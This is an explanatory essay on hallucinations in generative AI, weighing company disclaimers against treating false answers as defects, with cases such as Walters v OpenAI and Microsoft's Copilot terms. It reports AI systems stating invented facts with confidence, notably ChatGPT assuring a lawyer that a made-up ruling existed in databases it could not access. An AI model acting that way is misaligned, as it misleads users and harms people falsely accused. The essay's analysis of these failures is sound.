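# Factual errors in generative AI: eliminating them or warning users about them

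## What factual errors and warnings are, and how the practice of warning began

Generative AI products such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot sometimes make false statements when they answer users' questions. Such an error is usually called a hallucination, meaning a plausible but false statement that a model presents as fact. Most companies that offer these products treat hallucinations as a known limitation and post notices that the product can make mistakes. Critics treat them as a defect that the company should remove or pay for. A third view is that a model should decline to answer when it is likely to be wrong.

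In a well-known case from 2023, an American lawyer working on a suit against an airline asked ChatGPT whether a precedent it had supplied was real. ChatGPT answered that the decision, supposedly a federal appeals court ruling involving China Southern Airlines, "does indeed exist" and was in the legal databases Westlaw and LexisNexis. No court had issued the decision, and ChatGPT could not have checked because, as the software developer Simon Willison pointed out, it had no access to either database. ChatGPT's page carried a footer that read "May produce inaccurate information". Willison called that "a massive understatement", since it suggests an occasional slip, and here ChatGPT had supported one false claim with another.

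### Why a language model can state a falsehood fluently

Chatbots run on language models, programs that learn from a huge body of text to predict the next word. To answer a question, the model produces a likely next word, adds it to the text, and predicts again. It does not look the answer up unless the company has attached a search tool. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, acknowledges in its privacy policy that the most likely next words may not be the most accurate ones, according to ConductAtlas' *ChatGPT Factual Accuracy Disclaimer*.

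OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains why language models get some things wrong more than others. Spelling and the matching of brackets follow consistent rules, and a model with enough training text stops getting them wrong. A model can't work out a person's birthday from a rule. If the date is rare in the training text, the model learns that a birthday is a month and a number but not which ones, so it writes a plausible date. When OpenAI's researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of the doctoral dissertation of one of them, Adam Tauman Kalai, it gave three different titles, all wrong. It also gave three wrong dates for his birthday.

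The training text has no labels that mark statements as true or false, so the same procedure produces both true and false sentences, and a reader can't tell them apart by how well they're written. Later stages of training should remove the guesses, but they don't fully succeed. OpenAI attributes this to the usual tests, which give credit for a lucky guess and none for "I don't know".

OpenAI also uses the word hallucination more loosely. Its help page *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* applies it to any response that is not factually accurate, including overconfident answers to questions that have no clear answer. (The computer scientist Mary Shaw objects that the word humanises the software and makes plain errors look like quirks.) The narrower sense is more useful here because several related problems have different causes and remedies.

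Some errors are outdated facts. A model's training text stops at some date, and a statement that was correct then may be false now. The help page lists this "knowledge cutoff" separately from hallucination. The obvious remedy is retrieval, which means having the model look up documents and base its answer on them. But the model may misreport a document, or accurately report one that is wrong. A user can catch a misreported source by opening the link, but can't check an invented fact this way if it has no source.

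Fiction differs from hallucination because nobody presents it as fact. OpenAI's 2022 announcement of ChatGPT includes an example. The company gave two models the same false premise, that Christopher Columbus came to the US in 2015. The older model, InstructGPT, wrote that he did come and was very excited to be there. ChatGPT first gave the year of his death, 1506, and then proposed to pretend. Both models described a visit that never happened, but only InstructGPT's answer is a hallucination, because it presented the visit as fact.

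### The wording of the warnings

The most familiar warning is the line under the chat box. In 2025, ChatGPT's was "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Google put a similar label, "AI responses may include mistakes," on AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its search results. These are general warnings, fixed notices that any answer may be wrong, and their wording is the same whether the answer is a limerick or a drug dose.

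A targeted warning is one that the company ties to a particular answer, passage or type of question. Some are caveats inside the answer. Willison noted in 2023 that OpenAI was trying to train ChatGPT to add such caveats, though AI companies have since let most of the medical ones disappear. He proposed that the interface show tips within the conversation, because he thought a single sentence in a footer was far too little, even for people who had read it.

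Google tried a more precise kind of warning in September 2023 with Bard, the chatbot it later renamed Gemini. A user could press a button to have Bard's answer compared with the web. The check turned sentences green and linked them to a page if it found support for them, and turned sentences brown, as a sign of a likely mistake, if it could not trace them. The journalist Casey Newton asked why Google didn't run the check before showing the answer. A product director replied that people often don't need it, for instance when they ask for a poem. In *Certainly, Here is a Blog Post* (2024), Irina Raicu argued that this reasoning doesn't help people who ask factual questions, especially when the chatbot comes from a company whose name is a synonym for looking things up.

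A contractual disclaimer is a clause in the terms of use that denies any promise of accuracy or limits the company's liability. ITPro's *That language is no longer reflective of how Copilot is used today* collected several in April 2026. xAI, which makes Grok, has users agree not to rely on its output "as the sole source of truth or factual information". OpenAI's terms contain the same language and a warning that the service may not be "error free". Anthropic says that outputs from its model Claude "may not always be accurate".

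The advice in these clauses resembles the line under the chat box, and OpenAI's help page similarly advises users to use ChatGPT "as a first draft, not a final source". Users who never open the terms won't see the clauses, which can therefore do little to change how those users read an answer, but the company can cite them in a dispute.

### From the 2022 limitations list to the Copilot terms

Warnings about hallucination are older than ChatGPT. When Meta released its chatbot BlenderBot 2 in July 2021, it warned that the system was prone to hallucinations, which it defined as "confident statements that are not true". Meta released Galactica, a language model for scientific writing, on 15 November 2022 with a notice that began "Outputs may be unreliable!" It withdrew the model two days later over inaccurate and offensive output.

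When OpenAI (2022) announced ChatGPT on 30 November, it offered the chatbot as a free research preview and included a list of "Limitations" in the announcement. The first item was that ChatGPT "sometimes writes plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers". OpenAI called this "challenging" to fix and gave three reasons:

- In reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which the model's answers earn scores, there was no source of truth to score them against.
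- Training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions that it could answer correctly.
- In supervised training, the model imitates answers that people have written, but the ideal answer depends on what the model knows and not on what the person knows. A trainer who knows a date and writes it down may be teaching the model to supply dates, whether or not it has them.

The rest of the list covered various other problems. ChatGPT could claim not to know an answer, then answer correctly when the question was slightly rephrased. It was wordy, it guessed what ambiguous questions meant when it should have asked, and it sometimes produced harmful or biased text.

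This was a notice to people trying out an experiment. OpenAI asked them to report bad answers and ran a feedback contest with prizes of up to $500 in credits, but it did not advise them to check what ChatGPT told them. Raicu also noticed that the list fit awkwardly with the opening of the same announcement, where OpenAI advertised a chatbot that could "admit its mistakes".

The press repeated the list. In January, Axios' *What ChatGPT can't do* (2023) quoted it as an admission by ChatGPT's own creators. By November 2023, according to OpenAI's chief executive, a hundred million people were using ChatGPT every week. Most of them saw the footer rather than the launch post, and the footer left out the reasons. Its later versions added an instruction to check, so OpenAI, which in 2022 had asked users to help it find errors, was now asking them to catch errors for themselves.

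Microsoft went further in its contracts. Early in 2023 it added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, at first for people on a waiting list. Microsoft's *Bing Conversational Experiences and Image Creator Terms* described the service as "for entertainment purposes" and "not error-free", and told users not to use it "for advice of any kind". Microsoft kept this language when it renamed the chatbot Copilot.

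In the version that took effect on 24 October 2025, Microsoft (2025) made the sentence blunter: "Copilot is for entertainment purposes only." Microsoft tells users not to rely on Copilot "for important advice" and to use it at their own risk. Elsewhere in the document, it gives the more ordinary warning that Copilot "can make mistakes" and that users should check its information before acting on it. Microsoft also disclaims any warranty and has users agree to cover its losses from claims that arise from their use of Copilot.

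Reddit users spotted the entertainment line, and it was in the news by early April 2026. The Next Web's *Microsoft calls Copilot ‘entertainment only’ while charging $30 a month for it* (2026) contrasted it with years of promotion of Copilot as a tool for work, and repeated the site Android Authority's comparison of the line to the disclaimers that psychics use to avoid lawsuits. The headline overstates the contradiction, because the $30 product is Microsoft 365 Copilot, the business version, and the clause covers only the consumer versions, as the article acknowledges. Still, Microsoft describes the consumer Copilot as "your personal AI companion" at the top of the same terms.

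Microsoft replied that the phrase was "legacy language" from when Copilot began in Bing, that it no longer reflected how people use Copilot, and that the next update would change it. The company gave the same explanation to Windows Latest (2026), which reported on 10 April that the clause was still on Microsoft's site.

This accurately explains where the phrase came from, but it doesn't fully explain why the phrase was still there. Microsoft had "rewritten and reorganized" the terms only six months earlier, narrowing the ban on "advice of any kind" to important advice and adding the word "only" after "entertainment purposes". The same revision added terms for uses that are hard to describe as entertainment, including shopping through Copilot and Actions, which are tasks that Copilot carries out on the user's behalf and for which the user is "solely responsible".

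Microsoft (2026) has since revised its broader Services Agreement, effective 30 September 2026, and clarified which versions of Copilot the agreement covers. Its summary of the changes contains nothing about the line about entertainment, which is in the separate Copilot terms.

### What "eliminate the errors" can mean

People who want companies to eliminate the errors may be asking for different things. The strictest demand is for no false statements at all. OpenAI said in 2025 that accuracy, the share of all questions that a model answers correctly, will never reach 100 percent, because nobody can answer some questions from the information available. However, it maintains that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain by saying that it doesn't know. The demand is therefore coherent, but a chatbot that refused every question would satisfy it. OpenAI had also found in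 2022 that training a model to be cautious leads it to give fewer correct answers.

A more moderate demand is to eliminate only the false statements that the company could reasonably have avoided. People can disagree about what counts as reasonable. Bard's colour-coded check, for example, could flag likely mistakes, but Google ran it only when the user pressed a button. To decide whether Google could reasonably have avoided a falsehood that the check would have flagged if the user had pressed the button, someone has to weigh the burden of checking every response, including poems, against the harm from the errors that the check would have caught. Courts make judgments of this sort under fault-based liability, where a company is liable only if it failed to take reasonable care.

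One can also accept that errors will continue and ask the provider, the company that offers the product, to pay for the harm they cause. The nearest legal equivalent is strict liability, under which a company is liable for harm from a defective product even without proof that it was careless. Under Microsoft's Copilot terms, by contrast, the user promises to cover Microsoft's losses. Making the provider pay might also reduce the number of errors, because a company that bears the cost has a reason to look for fixes. Someone could doubt that prediction about incentives and still think it fair for the provider to pay.

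Much of the public argument treats these demands as one. If some errors are provably unavoidable, the demand for zero errors cannot be met. But that is no argument against compensation, and only a weak one against the claim that companies are skipping affordable precautions.

The sides mainly disagree about how far training can reduce false statements and how many useful answers users would lose as a result. They also disagree about whether people who see a warning check more, or check the right things. If warnings don't have these effects, users are as exposed to errors as before, and the company may be the main beneficiary. Another dispute is over what a company legally owes someone who saw the warning, believed the answer anyway, and was harmed.

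## The case for warning users and accepting some errors

In November 2025 the BBC asked Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, whether its Gemini model always tells the truth. Pichai said that Google had let Gemini use its search engine to make answers more accurate, but that models work by predicting what comes next and "are prone to errors". He said people should learn to use AI tools "for what they're good at", such as creative writing, and "not blindly trust everything they say". The interviewer then asked whether all the investment had made information less reliable. Pichai conceded that this "would be true" if people relied on AI systems alone, but said they also have journalists, teachers and doctors.

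Search Engine Journal's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai Says Information Ecosystem Is Richer Than AI* quotes the exchange at length. Its writer, Roger Montti, complains that the BBC's summary, "Don't blindly trust what AI tells you", turned Pichai's remark about AI as one source among many into one about distrust. Montti has a point, because Pichai's defence works only if people use the other sources.

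The case for warning users rests on the premise that no known method removes every error, and researchers have proved that under certain conditions none can. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in August 2025 that OpenAI would keep advising users to double-check answers until ChatGPT is "provably more reliable than a human expert across all domains". According to Free Press Journal's *Use ChatGPT as second opinion, not primary source*, GPT-5, OpenAI's newest model at the time, still gave wrong answers about 10 percent of the time. Turley's condition is very demanding, because a model that outdid every pharmacist on drug doses would still carry the warning if it trailed experts on tax law. Users also couldn't tell from the warning which subject the model was less reliable on.

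Gina Neff, a professor of responsible AI at Queen Mary University of London, replied to Pichai that AI systems "make up answers to please us", which is dangerous when the subject is health or news. BOOM's *Sundar Pichai Warns* reports that Neff wants Google to take more responsibility for accuracy and stop passing the problem to users. ima.press' *Sundar Pichai's interview with the BBC reveals AI's true worth* (2025) treats the interview as an admission that nobody can take Google's AI tools at face value. Pichai's advice to fall back on Google Search is also awkward, since many searches now return an AI Overview, which carries its own warning.

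### When checking is cheap

Tolerating errors is easiest to justify when people can spot them quickly. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) point out in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that the first AI products to catch on produced chat, images and short pieces of code. People can check these in seconds, so the effort of checking is tiny compared with the value of the output.

In a hypothetical example, a job takes an hour by hand, and an AI tool gets it wrong one time in five. The user checks every result and redoes the whole job by hand whenever they find an error.

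A user might need a short program that adds up a year of invoices, which would take an hour to write by hand. The user knows what one month should come to, so testing an AI tool's version takes two minutes. If the tool is wrong one time in five, and the user then spends the full hour writing the program by hand, the job takes 14 minutes on average. Even if the tool were wrong nine times out of ten, the average would be 56 minutes, still less than an hour.

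Now suppose the job is to find out whether a long lease has any clause that lets the landlord end it early, and the tool reports that it has none. To check that, the user has to read the whole lease, which takes an hour and is the same work as doing the job without the tool. With the tool, the job takes 72 minutes on average, so a user who checks properly would finish sooner without it.

If a job takes time *T* by hand, checking the tool's output takes *c*, and the tool is wrong with probability *p*, then using the tool saves time when *c* + *pT* < *T*. The lease does not meet this condition at any error rate above zero.

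The tool can still save the second user an hour if they skip the check. With one error in five, skipping saves time on average as long as each error sets the user back less than five hours. With one error in a hundred, that limit rises to a hundred hours. Better tools therefore give people less reason to check, though each remaining error does as much harm as before. The person who skips the check may also not be the one who loses the flat. Catalini and colleagues argue similarly that once checking costs too much, it becomes "privately rational" for companies that deploy AI agents to use unchecked output, while other people carry part of the risk.

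The invoice example also depends on the check finding the error. In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper* (2026), Sam Illingworth describes asking Claude to summarise a paper in April 2026. The summary presented the paper as proof that poetry boosts memory by 27 percent, but it was a qualitative study of poetry workshops about environmental change and had nothing to do with memory. Illingworth knew this because he had co-written it. His usual check, asking for the original source, takes about two minutes, but he thinks that with someone else's paper he could not have told from the summary that anything was wrong. So a reader who doesn't already know the subject has to check every answer, which takes an hour a day for someone who asks thirty questions.

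As models improve, the errors that remain may be the ones readers find hardest to notice. The linguist Emily Bender made this prediction in an Associated Press report on experts who doubt that anyone can fix hallucinations (O'Brien, 2023).

Checking an AI draft can be cheaper than writing one yourself, even when it costs far more than generating the draft. *VEX-Bench* (2026) compares the cost of generating false articles with AI and the cost of having an AI agent fact-check them. With two of the cheapest models, an article cost about 0.1 cents to write and over 20 cents to check. But someone who wants a draft compares the cost of checking it with the cost of writing it themselves, and 20 cents is little next to an hour's wages. The ratio matters much more to readers who never asked for the article. According to *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026),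 an author does the work of constructing an argument once, while everyone who wants to verify it has to do the work of checking it.

The argument for warning users is weaker when a provider shows the same text to many people. If a million readers each spend two minutes checking a search summary, the checking takes over 33,000 hours in total, when the provider could have checked it once.

### What stricter filtering would withhold

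A provider could cut errors by having its model answer only when it is nearly certain. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said this was possible in a 2023 conversation with Marc Benioff of the software company Salesforce, which Salesforce published, but he added that such a model "won't have the magic that people like so much". ITPro's *AI, hallucinations and Foo Fighters at Dreamforce 2023* reports that Benioff had taken the opposite view hours earlier at the same conference, saying, "They call them hallucinations. I call them lies." The president of Jasper, which sells AI writing tools to marketers, went further than Altman and told O'Brien that hallucinations were an "added bonus" because they gave customers ideas.

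The better argument for accepting some errors is that a cautious model would also withhold true answers. The usefulness of invention in marketing copy is irrelevant, because an invented slogan is fiction, not a hallucination, and a company can allow invention there without allowing it in answers about medicine.

In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) call this loss of correct answers a "utility tax" and estimate its size for models that answer factual questions without a search tool. A model's right and wrong answers often come with similar levels of confidence. A well-calibrated model is right 60 percent of the time when it is 60 percent confident, but it may be unable to tell which 40 percent of those answers are wrong. To avoid the errors, it has to withhold all of those answers, including the correct ones.

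In a simulation by Yona and colleagues, a model starts with 25 percent of its answers wrong. Given one right and one wrong answer, it is more confident in the right one 71 percent of the time, a rate similar to that of some published methods. To bring errors down to 5 percent, the model has to withhold 52 percent of its correct answers. On a thousand questions, that means withholding 390 correct answers along with roughly 200 wrong ones. If the model were more confident in the right answer 85 percent of the time, the highest rate Yona and colleagues found in the literature, it would still lose about 28 percent of its correct answers. The loss becomes negligible only at 95 percent or more.

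Whether that trade-off is a bad one depends on the question. Someone looking for leads on a family tree would probably rather have all thousand answers, while someone asking about drug doses might gladly lose two right answers to avoid one wrong one. The simulation is therefore evidence against using a single strict threshold for every question, but much weaker evidence against being strict where errors are dangerous.

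Yona and colleagues propose that models keep answering but say how sure they are of each answer, as a good doctor separates a diagnosis from a hunch. This works only if the expressed doubt varies from answer to answer. "A model that hedges uniformly provides no signal," they write, and the general warning under a chat box hedges every answer equally. Their case for accepting some errors therefore supports targeted warnings instead, which they admit current models are poor at giving. Targeted warnings would also miss the errors that a model makes with full confidence.

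### Adults and other fallible sources

Another argument for warnings is that adults can decide for themselves how far to trust a source that is open about its limits. Some people outside the industry hold this view. University of Edinburgh's *AI accuracy* tells staff and students that it is "your responsibility to apply due diligence" to any AI output they share. Willison, in *We need to tell people ChatGPT will lie to them*, wants a blunter warning than any company has given, but he also wants people to get help using the tool because it solves real problems for him. Google took a similar position in June 2026. It said of its AI Overviews that "people can dig deeper and verify", a defence that a Munich court had just rejected, as The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) reports.

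But people need some sign of how good an answer is to decide how far to trust it. Oleg Zendel, who researches search systems at RMIT University in Australia, thinks AI Overviews are useful but warns in RMIT's *Should you trust Google's AI Overview?* that the response "will always sound right". The links don't always help either. The Decoder cites an analysis by the startup Oumi in which 56 percent of the correct answers in AI Overviews were not supported by the sources Google linked.

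The British consumer group Which? asked chatbots what rights a customer has when a builder does a bad job. Gemini advised withholding money, but Which? said this could put the customer in breach of contract. The group found a "worrying mismatch" between how much consumers trust AI and how good its answers are. If that is right, many users aren't knowingly accepting the risk of errors. The argument from choice also doesn't cover people who never used the product, such as someone a chatbot falsely accuses of a crime.

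Defenders often add that every other source makes mistakes too. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in May 2025 that models "probably hallucinate less than humans, but they hallucinate in more surprising ways". According to Business Today's *Anthropic CEO says AI hallucinates less than humans now* (2025), he cited tests in which Claude models beat people on factual quizzes. He also pointed out that broadcasters, politicians and people in every profession make mistakes all the time. But he admitted that the confidence with which models state falsehoods might be a problem, according to BusinessGhana's *AI models hallucinate less than humans*.

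The second half of Amodei's remark weakens the first, because a source with fewer errors can still mislead people more often if they can't tell where the errors are. People are practiced at guessing where other people go wrong. They expect a friend to get a date wrong, but not to invent a court decision and then insist it is real.

Wikipedia is a closer match to a chatbot, since it is free, very widely used and carries a disclaimer that it does not guarantee its accuracy. But its readers all see the same article, and one who finds a mistake can correct it for everyone. Editors also warn readers about individual sentences by marking them "citation needed". A chatbot writes a new answer for each user, so a correction in one conversation doesn't reach the next person who asks. Editors of a printed encyclopedia can't correct it until the next edition, but they check the articles before publication.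 Any disclaimer is a small part of what makes either encyclopedia worth trusting.

The comparison with professionals also works against the defenders because, taken seriously, it would mean fault-based liability for AI companies. Patients accept that doctors are fallible, but a careless doctor can lose their licence and may have to pay damages.

### Liability and new products

Many who favour warnings resist that last step because they fear that heavy liability would keep useful products off the market. The law professor Eugene Volokh made this argument in The Volokh Conspiracy's *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability*. Companies would have to pay to defend even the suits they won. Juries might wrongly conclude that a safer design had been possible. Insurers might refuse cover, and newcomers, unlike the richest companies, could not do without it. To be safe, companies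 would restrict what their models write about named people, so users would lose accurate information as well as false information.

Eric Goldman, another law professor, attributes the internet's growth to light regulation in the 1990s and expects strict regulation to stifle generative AI (*Generative AI Is Doomed*, 2024). Faster, Please's *The negative feedback loop that could 'doom' AI* agrees and singles out Section 230, the American law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. The analogy is imperfect because a chatbot's answers are not posted by other users.

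Volokh, who calls the question hard, also responds that other industries have raised the same fears about design-defect suits, and that American law has generally allowed the suits anyway. The theory is that innovators shouldn't profit at the expense of the people they injure, and that the threat of damages pushes them towards safer designs. Another contributor to The Volokh Conspiracy thinks that too little liability is the more reasonable fear, given the industry's political influence and how readily courts and legislatures grant immunity.

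Clay Calvert of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank in Washington, argues that lighter liability can also create good incentives. His example is *Walters v. OpenAI*, in which a radio host sued because ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that a lawsuit accused the host of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because the company had warned users and taken reasonable care to reduce errors. In AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025), Calvert writes that the ruling encourages companies to warn users and keep working on accuracy, and journalists to verify what chatbots tell them.

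*Walters v OpenAI* is a narrow basis for that conclusion. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, stresses that only one person received the false statement, and that he already knew ChatGPT's limitations and worked out that the statement was false before acting on it. Calvert (2025) had noted in *Suing OpenAI for ChatGPT-Produced Defamation* that he was also a friend of the radio host. A case in which a reader believed the accusation and repeated it would be a better test of the incentives.

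Goldman worries about regulation, but he also sees problems in the ruling. In his blog post *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, he observes that if disclaimers are enough to defeat defamation claims, lawsuits of this kind are pointless. The incentive to improve accuracy that Calvert describes would then largely disappear. Goldman adds that OpenAI is big enough to set the industry standard by which courts judge its care, while smaller companies may struggle to meet that standard. A lenient rule could therefore hurt newcomers too.

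A law clinic at New York University urged the Georgia court to reject both sides' "all-or-nothing" positions and ask whether OpenAI could have prevented the error with a different design, according to Law360's *Amicus Warns Against Immunity, Lays Out Path Forward In ChatGPT Defamation Case* (2025). Under that test, a company would not pay for errors that nobody knows how to prevent, but it would still have to hire experts to argue about what was feasible. Volokh expects small companies to find that expense the hardest to bear.

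## The case for treating false statements as defects

The view that a false statement is a defect resembles the hierarchy of controls, a rule that safety engineers apply to machines and chemicals. Under this rule, whoever is responsible for a hazard should first try to remove it, then try to shield people from it, and then warn them about any danger that remains.

### Why safety engineers put warnings last

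The US public health agency CDC's *Hierarchy of Controls* sets out five levels for workplaces. An employer should first eliminate the hazard, for instance by no longer using a toxic chemical. If that isn't possible, the next options are a safer substitute and then engineering controls such as barriers and ventilation. Training and other changes to working practices come fourth, and protective equipment comes last. The top three levels work better because they depend little on what workers do, while the other two need constant effort from workers and supervisors. University of Notre Dame's *Hierarchy of Controls* includes a version from the American standard ANSI Z10, which puts warnings on the fourth level.

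The safety hierarchy for consumer products is shorter: design the hazard out, guard against it, or warn users. *The Safety Hierarchy and Its Role in Safety Decisions* (Laughery, 2020) cites the National Safety Council's 1989 account of it. The guard on a circular saw covers the blade even if the user hasn't read the manual, while a warning sticker works only if the user notices it and keeps following it. Warnings therefore offer "a lesser guarantee of success", according to *Mitigating Product Hazards via User Warnings Alone*.

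Warnings also tend to fail where people most need them. According to Visual Expert, a site about human factors, they have the least effect on people who see no risk. The danger of a saw is visible, but a fluent false answer looks like a true one, so users may not see the risk.

In Compliance Magazine's *Navigating the "Safety Hierarchy"* calls the idea "simplistic" and notes that plaintiffs' experts like to use it against manufacturers. The caution is fair, because the hierarchy only ranks methods and can't show that a safer design exists for a particular product.

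### From machines to answers

The levels apply fairly easily to a chatbot. Training a model not to make a false statement would be elimination. Using a database lookup instead of the model's own answer about a shop's opening hours would be substitution. Running Bard's colour-coded check before showing the answer would have been a guard, and the line under the chat box is a warning.

A chatbot produces false sentences by the same process as true ones, so removing the hazard can remove some of the benefit. This difference from physical hazards helps the companies. In the simulation by Yona and colleagues, a model had to withhold about half of its correct answers to bring its errors down to 5 percent. The hierarchy allows for this and does not require a company to remove every error regardless of the benefit lost. Under the CDC guide, employers should weigh the new risks of any substitute against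 the old ones.

General AI warnings also differ from product labels in ways that support the critics. People can tell from a bleach label which bottle is dangerous and what not to do with it. A general AI warning appears on true and false answers alike, so users can't tell from it which answers are false. Wearing goggles makes a saw safer to use, but following the AI warning means looking for the answer somewhere else, which repeats the work the AI was supposed to do.

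*Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) applies the engineers' reasoning to AI agents in businesses. It accepts that models will keep hallucinating and proposes building a system around the model so that no hallucination reaches the user "unnoticed, unflagged, or uncorrected". Flagging a doubtful passage counts as protection, but the system has to detect the problem first. The paper is less persuasive when it dismisses a consumer chatbot's hallucination as "an annoyance", because some of these errors have seriously damaged people's reputations.

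### Who is able to reduce the errors

Users can only check a model's answers one at a time, but its provider can change the model. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, attribute false statements to providers' design choices. Truthfulness is one of several goals, alongside helpfulness, profit and customer adoption. People rate the model's answers during training, and some evidence suggests that they find assertive answers more believable, so their ratings can reward a confident tone. Providers could hire expert raters, select training text more carefully or commission audits.

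Wachter and colleagues worry most about subtle errors, which they include in a broader category called "careless speech" along with one-sided and incomplete answers. In December 2023 they asked Microsoft's Bing why Boris Johnson, the former British prime minister, had been indicted. Johnson had never been indicted, but Bing mixed up facts about him and Donald Trump, described a scandal, and linked to a real *Financial Times* article about both men's troubles. A user who clicked the link would have found an article about the right politician in a reputable newspaper, and would have had to read it to learn that it didn't support the answer.

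Some philosophers doubt that factual errors by generative AI are malfunctions. In "ChatGPT is bullshit" (2024), Hicks, Humphries and Slater use the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech produced with indifference to whether it is true. They argue that a language model fits this description whether or not it has intentions, because a model without intentions can't intend to convey the truth, and any intentions it does have come from its design, which is meant to produce convincing text.

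Hicks and colleagues dislike the word "hallucination" because it suggests that the model has misperceived something and that better sources would fix the problem. They expect a model with access to a database to use it to make its text more convincing, but not necessarily more accurate. Their examples are from 2023, when connecting ChatGPT to the mathematical software Wolfram Alpha improved its answers only moderately. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* is somewhat more positive about retrieval, saying that it reduces unsupported claims but doesn't eliminate them.

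If a model is indifferent to truth by design, correcting individual falsehoods won't fix the problem. The company would have to change what it trains the model to do, or stop offering it for jobs that depend on accuracy. But a machine can be indifferent to truth and still be reliable. Buyers expect a thermometer to be accurate because its maker has tested it against known temperatures. Wachter and colleagues also think the label goes too far, since providers do train their models towards truth, among other goals. Hicks and colleagues therefore make a stronger case that the fault lies in the design than that the design can't be improved.

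The case for fixing errors at the source is stronger when a system has many users. According to the CDC guide, engineering controls cost more at first than protective equipment but tend to be cheaper to run, especially when they protect many workers. Similarly, correcting an error in a search summary protects everyone who would have read it.

*If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) estimates that Google's AI Overviews produce 16,000 erroneous summaries every second, based on an error rate of about 10 percent and more than five trillion searches a year. This assumes that every search produces a summary, which is not the case. If only one search in ten did, there would still be about 1,600 erroneous summaries a second. Most of them would be harmless, but a general warning leaves readers to find the harmful ones themselves.

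### A notice that contradicts the advertisement

Wachter and colleagues also compare companies' descriptions of their products with their disclaimers. In 2023 Microsoft said the new Bing was like "a research assistant, personal planner, and creative partner" and invited people to "Get an actual answer". Elsewhere it warned that Bing "will sometimes misrepresent the information it finds".

In 2024, Google recommended that Gemini users check answers with a button that compares them with the web. It also warned that the button can make mistakes, that a page that seems to support an answer may contradict it, and that the page itself may be wrong. Someone who follows this advice has to read and evaluate the sources, which is the work a research assistant is supposed to save them.

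Wachter and colleagues complain that users are "only meekly warned", which a stronger warning might fix. MacCarthy (2025), who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, thinks no warning would be enough, however it was worded. In *AI Companies Should be Liable for the Illegal Conduct of AI Chatbots*, he imagines a carmaker announcing that its brakes sometimes fail, that it doesn't know why, and that drivers should not rely on them. Nobody would accept this, because brakes are meant to stop the car.

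The comparison with faulty brakes fits a search summary, which is only meant to answer the question, better than a chatbot that people also use to write poems. It also assumes that AI companies know how to build a model that hardly ever states a falsehood, as carmakers know how to build brakes that hardly ever fail, and this is disputed.

A German case supports the idea that a product's purpose creates expectations. When people typed a businessman's name into Google, autocomplete suggested "fraud" and "Scientology". The Federal Court of Justice knew that the suggestions reflected other people's searches, but it ruled for the businessman in 2013 and accepted that users expect such suggestions to have some real connection with the person. Wachter and colleagues consider this the most promising precedent for a duty on AI companies, though the court required Google to act only after someone reported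 the problem.

Companies also selectively accept or deny responsibility for their AI's output, according to the Prindle Institute (2026), which publishes on ethics. After the chatbot on Air Canada's website promised a customer a discount, the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. Schneier and Sanders object to letting companies choose whether to honour or disown their chatbots' statements.

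### People who never saw the warning

A warning addresses the person reading the answer, but a false answer may harm someone else. Google's AI summary falsely identified Ashley MacIsaac, a Canadian fiddler, as a sex offender, and he is suing in Ontario. The University of Technology Sydney (2026) describes two more cases. Google's summaries linked two Munich publishers to scams, based partly on a law firm's notice about a different company. In 2025 a Sydney newspaper credited a graphic designer for illustrating a story about a three-year-old's disappearance in 1970, and Google's summary named the designer as the alleged murderer. Google quickly corrected that error, but the designer had never agreed to the risk and could not have prevented the error by being more careful.

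A defender of warnings could reply that they protect such people indirectly, by prompting readers to check. The journalist to whom ChatGPT falsely linked the radio host Mark Walters to embezzlement did check, but he suspected Walters first. Walters's lawyer, John Monroe (2025), quotes the journalist's testimony that the answer was "very convincing" in *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment*. The journalist learned the truth only by contacting the man who was supposedly suing Walters. Someone deciding whether to hire a stranger would be more likely to choose another candidate than to investigate, and the stranger would never know why. Monroe writes that Walters himself cannot tell whether he lost business.

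OpenAI had pointed to its many warnings. Monroe answers that libel law "would be very different indeed" if "a liberal sprinkling of disclaimers" were enough to avoid liability. He compares OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who begins, "I don't know if this is true or not, but". He argues that the warnings even count against the company, because they prove it knew ChatGPT invents things. The court still ruled for OpenAI.

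Monroe's last point needs some care, because a newspaper that prints corrections every week can know that it makes mistakes without knowing which of today's sentences are false. The warnings are better evidence that OpenAI could foresee this kind of harm. Bhardwaj (2026) argues in *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots* that American courts should hold companies responsible for harms they can foresee. He objects to terms of use that put the responsibility on users, and denies that his position is hostile to innovation.

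### Whether this demands perfection

None of these critics asks for a model that is never wrong, although the most common objection to their standard is that no company can meet it because nobody can build such a model. Even *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* promises only that the surrounding system will stop the model's errors.

Wachter and colleagues ask companies to reduce errors, a position closest to the moderate demand to eliminate only the avoidable ones. They propose a duty to "minimize" careless speech, although their title mentions a duty to tell the truth. They think a complete fix would require an exhaustive and widely accepted body of knowledge to check answers against, and they don't want any single institution to decide what is true. Companies would have to draw on more varied sources and report publicly on how they align their models with the facts. The University of Oxford's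 (2024) summary of the proposal adds built-in fact-checking and confidence scores. The duty's weakness is that it doesn't specify how much effort is enough.

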